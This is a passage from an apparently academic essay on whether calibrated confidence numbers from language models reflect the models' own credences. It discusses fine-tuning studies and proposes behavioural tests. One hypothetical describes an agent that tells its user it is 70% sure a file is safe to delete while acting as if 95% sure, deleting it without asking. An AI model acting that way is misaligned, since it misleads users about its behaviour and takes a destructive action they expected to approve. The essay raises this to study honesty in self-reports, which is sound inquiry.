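If the trained number expresses a credence, training should also improve other behaviour that depends on that credence. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested a limited form of this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They sampled each model's answers to a question several times, measured how often the most common answer appeared, and converted this share into the accuracy that usually went with it. They then trained the model to state the result, which in effect moved an outside correction into the model.

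On new questions from the subjects in the training data, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17, while its accuracy hardly changed. On grade-school maths, calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The improvements were smaller on medical, legal and other unfamiliar questions.

In the second task, the model chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. This requires only a ranking, so a model that had learned to base its answers on a single credence should have improved at it without further training. But training on either numerical confidence or comparisons didn't reliably improve performance on the other. Training on both gave broader improvements. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that the models partly learned separate ways of reporting confidence, though both could still depend on a shared internal signal.

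Both tasks elicit reports, so even perfect transfer between them wouldn't show that the number guides action. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on 100 questions and chooses to answer all of them when the penalty for a wrong answer is 4. After training, it states 70% on 60 of them and still states 95% on the other 40. The experimenter then offers the same choice between answering and declining, without asking for confidence. The training has changed more than the model's reports if it now declines mainly the 60, but only the reports if it still answers all 100.

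The training might also just make the model more cautious. To check, the experimenter can train a second copy on the same numbers shuffled among the questions. A copy that had only become more cautious would decline more often but wouldn't pick out the right 60. A third copy, trained on another model's success rates, would control for learning which questions are generally hard. Moon used this control when training models to abstain.

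A number's origin in training doesn't count against it on any of the three views. Weather forecasters also learn from feedback to give accurate probabilities, and the probabilities are still theirs. On the dispositional view, a trained number becomes the model's credence when the model's other choices come to fit it. On the representational view, its status depends on whether training linked it to a state that the model uses elsewhere. A trained number would qualify most easily on the report-as-action view, since training has shaped the report towards a goal, but that view still needs a way to distinguish a credence from an imitation of a well-calibrated speaker.

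### Honest and useful numbers

One objection is that this standard is too demanding, because a model can give an honest and useful number without ever acting on it. A doctor who sees "70%" can order another test whether or not the model would have done so. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves accept that people may be able to trust a system without examining its internal states if its measure of uncertainty is reliable enough.

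The objection is right about usefulness. If the user makes every decision, the number's accuracy matters more than whose credence it is, and the company should show 70% rather than 95%. Whose credence it is matters more when the model makes decisions too. Suppose an agent tells its user that it is 70% sure a file is safe to delete, but acts as though it were 95% sure. The user would expect the agent to ask before deleting the file, but it wouldn't, so the number may mislead the user about the agent's behavior even if it is a good estimate of whether the file is safe to delete.

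Keeling and Street cite a distinction by Amanda Askell and colleagues between two senses of honesty: giving accurate information and being honest about one's own internal state. "Answers like this are right 70% of the time" can be honest in the first sense even if nothing the model does depends on it. "I am 70% sure" also makes a claim about the model, which is false if the model's credence is 0.95. The false claim needn't be a lie, since the model may have no access to the state that guides its choices. The company can avoid making that claim by showing the first sentence instead of the second.

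### A credence in one domain

A model may also act on a number in one domain and not in another. GPT-4o's confidence predicted whether it would defend an answer but not which side of a bet it would take. A model could likewise use its confidence to decide when to decline trivia questions but ignore it when editing files.

Such a model may still have credences. A surgeon may weigh risks carefully at work and ignore them at a casino, and we would still say she has credences about surgery. On the representational view too, a signal can be more or less belief-like depending on how widely the model uses it. A claim that a credence is the model's own should therefore name the model, the signal, the subject and the actions that the experimenter tested.

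If the number predicts only whether the model says "I don't know" to one format of question, it could be a narrow credence, but a learned rule for that format explains the result just as well. The case for a credence gets stronger when the same number predicts an action the model didn't practise, such as paying for a search, and when the model's choice changes correctly with the penalty.

The experimenter should also check whether order or scale fails to transfer. Suppose a model trained on trivia declines legal questions in the right order but at the wrong penalties. It may still have degrees of belief about law that its numbers don't match. An operator could then measure the model's legal choices at known payoffs and fit a new correction to them, though that correction would estimate what the model believes rather than how often it is right. If the order is also wrong, the number isn't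 the model's credence about law.
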